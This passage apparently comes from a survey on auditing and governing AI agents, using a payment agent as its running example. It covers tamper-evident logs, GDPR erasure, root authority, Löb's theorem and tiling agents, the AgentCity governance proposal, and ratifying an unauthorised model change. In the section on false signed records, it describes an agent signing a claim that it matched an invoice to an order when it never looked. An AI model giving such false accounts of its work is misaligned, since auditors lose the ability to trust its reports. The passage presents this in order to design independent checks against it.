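Systems that combine machine learning with rules scored 0.50, and those that combine it with human review scored 0.17. If "partly" counts as half, the rule engine scores 0.92 and the agents score 0.17.

Solozobov defined the six parts in earlier work and rated all 24 combinations by reasoning about how each kind of system is built, without examining the logs of any working system. The zero applies only to systems in which one agent divides a task among others, using language models whose answers vary. The payment agent, which works alone with a few tools, might score higher.

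Some ratings are debatable. Solozobov gives ordinary machine learning a "yes" for its logic because a company can store the weights and reproduce the result. A company could largely do this with a language model too, if it ran the model itself, fixed the random choices and used chips that rounded numbers consistently. Reproducing an answer does not explain it, but if agents got the same rating for logic, their score would rise to 0.17, level with machine learning under human review.

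Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, its limits, the rules it checked and the tasks it passed on. This would raise the ratings for two parts of the agents' record, the signs of quality and the interventions, to "partly". It would also improve the evidence about the information available and the order of events, though both would stay at "partly". The ratings for logic and thresholds would not change. The proposal depends on the cooperation of outside suppliers, who may refuse to reveal what their models do.

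The payment check is a rule engine, so the company can record almost everything about why it permitted a payment, but it is much harder to establish why the agent proposed the payment.

### When a signed record is false

A person or program can sign a false statement, deliberately or by accident. Solozobov gives the example of a fraud detector that rates a transaction's risk at 0.62 because its data is out of date, when current data would have produced a score of 0.85. The lower score falls below the threshold for human review. The log accurately records what the system received, so it looks like the log of a safe transaction. A false alarm would have led to a review, but a missed fraud may leave no further trace.

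An agent's explanation of its own decision can be false too. Language models can cite rules that had no influence on what they did. The payment agent could sign a statement that it matched the August invoice to an order, and the signature would be valid even if the agent had never looked for an order.

The best remedy is evidence from a source the signer does not control. The supplier database could log every search, so an auditor could see that the agent had made none. Better still, the payment check could look up the order directly and block the payment if none exists. The company could also regularly compare the data its systems used with the original sources, which would reveal outdated records without waiting for a fraud to be discovered.

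None of this guarantees the truth, because the order in the database could be false. But to deceive the auditor, someone would have to corrupt two systems in matching ways.

### When the law requires erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Suppose a freelance photographer asks a company she supplies to erase her home address and bank details. If the details are in a chain of linked records, deleting them breaks the chain. *Always-On Agents* notes that honouring such a request in a ledger designed to prevent any revision would break the ledger's own rule.

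The company can avoid much of this conflict by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash in the chain. It can then delete the data and add a signed record of who authorised the deletion. But a plain hash may not be enough. If an account number has eight digits, a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. The company should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

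After the deletion, the chain is still intact, but an auditor can no longer check whether the payment went to the right account. If a later proof depends on that fact, He and Yu's test would return "indeterminate". An independent auditor could check the step before the deletion and sign the result, but later auditors would have to trust that signature. For a simple rule, such as "the account number matched the approved list", a zero-knowledge proof made before the deletion could reduce the need for that trust.

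The company also has to find every copy of the data, including the agent's summaries. If it has kept a record of what the agent derived from each source, it can delete or rewrite those derived records too. Proving that nothing remains is harder. The survey cites research on removing data from trained models, where a dishonest provider secretly kept the data and still passed the check.

Erasure also limits what anyone can prove about training. If a developer trains a model on the photographer's data and then deletes the data, nobody can repeat that training exactly. Removing the data's influence from the model's weights is a separate problem, called *machine unlearning*. The survey reports that when training has several stages, the result of unlearning depends on their order, so the developer needs a detailed training history to unlearn the data properly.

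## Who authorises the first step, and what if an early step proves invalid?

An inductive proof checks each change to the payment agent against the state before it. January has no earlier state, so the auditor has to ask what entitled the head of accounts to create the agent and give it 100 units. The answer leads back through other people's decisions:

1. The finance director gave her the right to spend the company's money.
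2. The board appointed the finance director.
3. The shareholders elected the board under the company's articles.
4. Company law gives the articles their force.
5. A legislature passed that law under a constitution.

Philosophers call such a series a *regress*, because every answer raises the same question again. In practice it stops at something people accept without further authorisation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the ultimate rule by which officials recognise law is neither valid nor invalid, and that it exists because they use it.

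Chains of authorisation in computer systems end in much the same way. A browser trusts a website because a chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate, which the issuer signed with its own key. That signature shows only that the holder of the key made the certificate. The browser accepts the root certificate because the browser's maker put it on a list of trusted ones. Zhu and Wang similarly assume, in their proofs about populations of agents, that someone has already admitted the issuer of the first grant as an outside authority. If that was a mistake, the proofs no longer apply.

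The first grant in an agent's lineage is its *root authority*. An auditor rarely needs to trace authority back to the constitution. If a supplier disputes a payment but neither side questions the finance director's powers, the auditor can stop at the finance director.

### Four possible roots

An agent's authority could start with its owner, a regulator, a contract or a vote.

| Root | Why people might accept it | Where it falls short |
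|---|---|---|
| Owner | The money and the systems belong to the owner | The owner cannot give away other people's rights |
| Regulator | A statute gives it power to protect the public | It covers only the uses named in the statute |
| Contract | The parties agreed to it | It does not bind people who never agreed |
| Vote | Those affected took part | Someone must first decide who may vote |

The company is the natural root for the payment agent's budget because it owns the money. It could not authorise the agent to search a supplier's files, which would require the supplier's agreement. If the company used an agent to rate freelance drivers, its approval and contracts might not protect the drivers enough, which is a reason for a regulator to set conditions. One agent may therefore need several roots, each for a different part of its authority.

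A vote is the least self-sufficient source of initial authority, because someone must first decide who can vote. This matters more for AI agents than for people, because if every agent had one vote, an owner could start a thousand copies and outvote everyone else.

### Changing the rules

The regress arises again whenever the company changes its rules. Suppose it decides in June that two managers must approve every new tool. It needs a rule about who may make that decision, and another about who may change that rule.

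The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a rule for making amendments cannot authorise its own replacement. The reasoning would contradict itself, starting from the premise that only the old procedure is valid and concluding that only the new one is. Attaching dates to the rules removes the contradiction, since the old procedure can be valid until 1 June and the new one afterwards. In practice, though, one legitimate amendment could still remove the spending limit's protection and the next could abolish the limit.

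Some constitutions make certain rules unamendable. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity. An unamendable spending limit would protect the company from a stolen key or a manager under pressure, but it would also make any mistake in the limit permanent.

In 2016 investors put about 150 million dollars into The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June an attacker used a flaw in the program to move about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency out of the fund, and the investors had no quick way to correct the code. In July most of the people running Ethereum's software adopted a new version that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic. The people who chose which software to run therefore had the final authority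 over whether the transfer was reversed.

An unamendable rule can also be bypassed. If the payment agent can never spend more than 100 units but any manager can create agents, the company can get round the limit by creating a new one. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how tightly the company controls who may create agents.

### Can an agent vouch for its successor?

A theorem in logic limits what an agent can achieve by proving its successor trustworthy, so such a proof might not remove the need for outside approval after January.

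Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, for any statement P:

if T proves "if T can prove P, then P is true", then T proves P

A consistent system T cannot prove, for every statement P, that its own proofs of P are reliable. One example is when P is "0 = 1". If T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

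Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve the agent's goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is supposed to find actions that the agent has not thought of.
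2. The agent can prove that the successor will act only when T proves that the action achieves the goal.
3. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "T proves that the action achieves the goal" to "the action achieves the goal", whatever the action is.
4. That would require T to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which Löb's theorem rules out.

The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could approve only those with even weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in their model, but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide.

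Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, first described in 2003, looks more promising. This theoretical program may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber showed that every such rewrite is the best choice by the program's own measure of success, if its axioms are sound. The two results are compatible because his theorem does not guarantee that the program will find a proof for any particular rewrite. The obstacle suggests that proofs will be hardest to find for rewrites that let the new version act on its own proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the later system of coding agents, avoids this difficulty by testing new versions on programming tasks instead of proving them better.

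Later work eases the problem by giving up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any margin. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that learns to trust its future estimates. If it assumes that it will later consider a statement at least 90% likely, it will eventually treat the statement as about that likely already. The method is far too slow to use in practice, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. An agent can also trust its successors too readily. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that such an agent can postpone a task forever, because each version expects the next to do it.

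The company can still test the May model, since neither the payment agent nor its engineers act on formal proofs. Even a perfect proof that the new model recognises forged invoices would not show that the engineer had the right to install it. An approval counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it, whereas a proof can come from anyone, including the agent itself, because anyone competent can check it.

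### Separate bodies for rules, execution and judgement

Proof cannot replace the root authority, but the people who hold it can divide its powers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes systems in which the same agents plan the work, carry it out and judge the result. It proposes dividing these tasks as a state divides power among a legislature, an executive and courts. Agents would write the rules for each job as *smart contracts*, blockchain programs that execute their terms automatically. Ordinary software would do the work within those rules, and people would settle disputes and could stop the system.

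*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out a rule-making procedure. Suppose agents from several companies process invoices together and need to decide which of them will check bank details. A proposal needs at least five sponsors. After up to three rounds of debate, each agent ranks all the options, and the vote counts only if at least 60% take part. The option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software then checks the winning option against a constitution before a "clerk" agent turns it into a contract.

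Agents cannot change the constitution. A panel of at least five people can change it, freeze agents and order penalties. Every agent inherits a link to a human owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. Humans therefore hold the root authority, and agents make the rules for particular tasks.

Some of the paper's claims go further than its design supports. Ruan and Zhang call unconstitutional legislation "impossible", but the software checks only the budget, whether agents have the necessary skills, the separation of the branches, and the dependencies between tasks. A rule that unfairly favoured one company's suppliers could pass all four checks. They also assume that the clerk agents are honest. They calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67% to 80% of the project's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But anyone who could gain more than that, for example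 by stealing the whole sum, would still profit.

Little of this exists yet.

| Part | Status in the papers |
|---|---|
| Blockchain | Running, according to Ruan |
| Court, constitutional checker and voting system | "At the conceptual level" |
| Case study of international payments | A design exercise that uses about 8 of more than 60 planned governing bodies |
| AgentCity pilot studies | Five agents with mock contracts |
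| Main AgentCity experiment | 40 runs with 200 agents each planned, no results reported |

Ruan and Zhang describe all their claims as hypotheses, and even the planned experiment would simulate the human panel. Both papers come from the NetX Foundation, which has its own blockchain and digital currency and therefore an interest in the proposed solution. Ruan accepts that a single company could apply the same principles with an ordinary database.

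Dividing power also leaves the problem of who oversees the overseers. Ruan puts a human board at the top, answerable to regulators and the public, but offers no formal proof that the chain of oversight ends there. Elsewhere Ruan gives the final position to the constitutional checker, software that might be able to override the board. Creating the first bodies raises a similar problem, because a new body would need a review by the court and then a vote, and the court cannot review its own creation. Ruan lists eight bodies that would have to exist at the start, so their founders would need some other authority to set them up.

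For the payment agent, a division of duties like Clark and Wilson's would solve much of this problem. Whoever writes the spending rules should not also install the software that applies them or judge complaints about the results.

### An unauthorised change discovered in November

Suppose the security manager was away in May and a deputy signed the approval for the new model. Everyone, including the deputy, believed that deputies had the authority to do this. In November the auditor finds that they did not. Since May, the agent and its July copy have paid 40 invoices worth 50 units, which leaves 20 of the original 100.

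Surapani and colleagues also suggest credentials that lapse whenever the agent changes. These would have stopped it in May, but only until the deputy signed again.

The company could **cancel everything** that followed from the change. Revoking the May version in a ledger like Zhu and Wang's would also cut off the July copy, but their protocol does not reverse payments. To undo those, the company would have to ask suppliers to refund payments for goods it had received, and would then owe them the same amounts again. Cancelling as much as possible makes sense if an attacker installed the model, because every payment is suspect.

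The company could instead **ratify the change**. In the law of agency, a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, and the approval generally takes effect as if the authority had existed from the start. The principal must know the important facts, and ratification cannot take away rights that others have acquired in the meantime. The security manager would have better evidence than in May, with six months of payments to examine. But if the company ratifies such changes routinely, engineers will learn to install models before seeking approval. The approval must also carry its true date. It cannot change who signed in May, so the May step remains illegitimate even though the company has accepted its consequences.

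The third response is to **authorise the agent again from an independent root**. The company stops both copies, has someone independent evaluate the current version, and issues a grant that does not rely on the deputy's approval. Zhu and Wang allow descendants of a revoked version to continue only in this way. A new inductive proof can start in November, but the months since May remain unproved. The company should limit the new grant to the 20 remaining units, because granting another 100 would allow the agent to spend 180 in total.

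Who can issue the new grant depends on where the fault lies. The deputy's mistake does not affect the finance director's authority, so the finance director could issue it. If the auditor had found that the finance director never had the right to let anyone create agents, the company would have to get the new grant from the board.

If the mistake was honest, the company should combine the last two responses. It can ratify the payments that suppliers earned, investigate the doubtful ones, and require independent authorisation before the agent pays anyone else.

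### How the law treats invalid acts

The law makes a similar distinction between *void* acts, which never had any legal effect, and *voidable* acts, which are effective until someone has them set aside. In English and American law, a person who buys a stolen car generally does not become its owner, even if they bought it honestly. If the seller had instead tricked the original owner into selling the car, that first sale would usually be voidable, and an honest buyer could keep the car if they bought it before the original owner cancelled the first sale. By analogy, the company could treat an attacker's installation of a model as void and the deputy's honest mistake as voidable.

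The *de facto officer doctrine* protects decisions made by people who appear to hold public office but whose appointments turn out to be defective. Without it, one faulty appointment could undo years of judgments and licences, even though members of the public cannot investigate every official they deal with.

*Ryder v. United States* (1995) shows a limit to this protection. A military appeals court had upheld the conviction of James Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard, but the appointments of two of its judges breached the Constitution. A higher military court let the decision stand under the doctrine. The US Supreme Court gave Ryder a new hearing before a properly appointed panel because he had challenged the appointments before those same judges. The company could adopt a similar rule. A supplier who objected in time would get a new decision from someone entitled to make it, while undisputed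 payments would stand.

The analogy fails in several respects. Suppliers rely on the company, not on the model's apparent authority, and most will not know which model the agent uses. Ordinary contract law already protects them. The company also has less excuse than a member of the public, because it could have checked the deputy's powers in its own records.

The most important difference is that an agent, unlike a judge, can pass its memory to its successors, so a false note about a supplier could mislead the next model. The company can let the 40 payments stand and still check every note the model wrote before the next version uses it.
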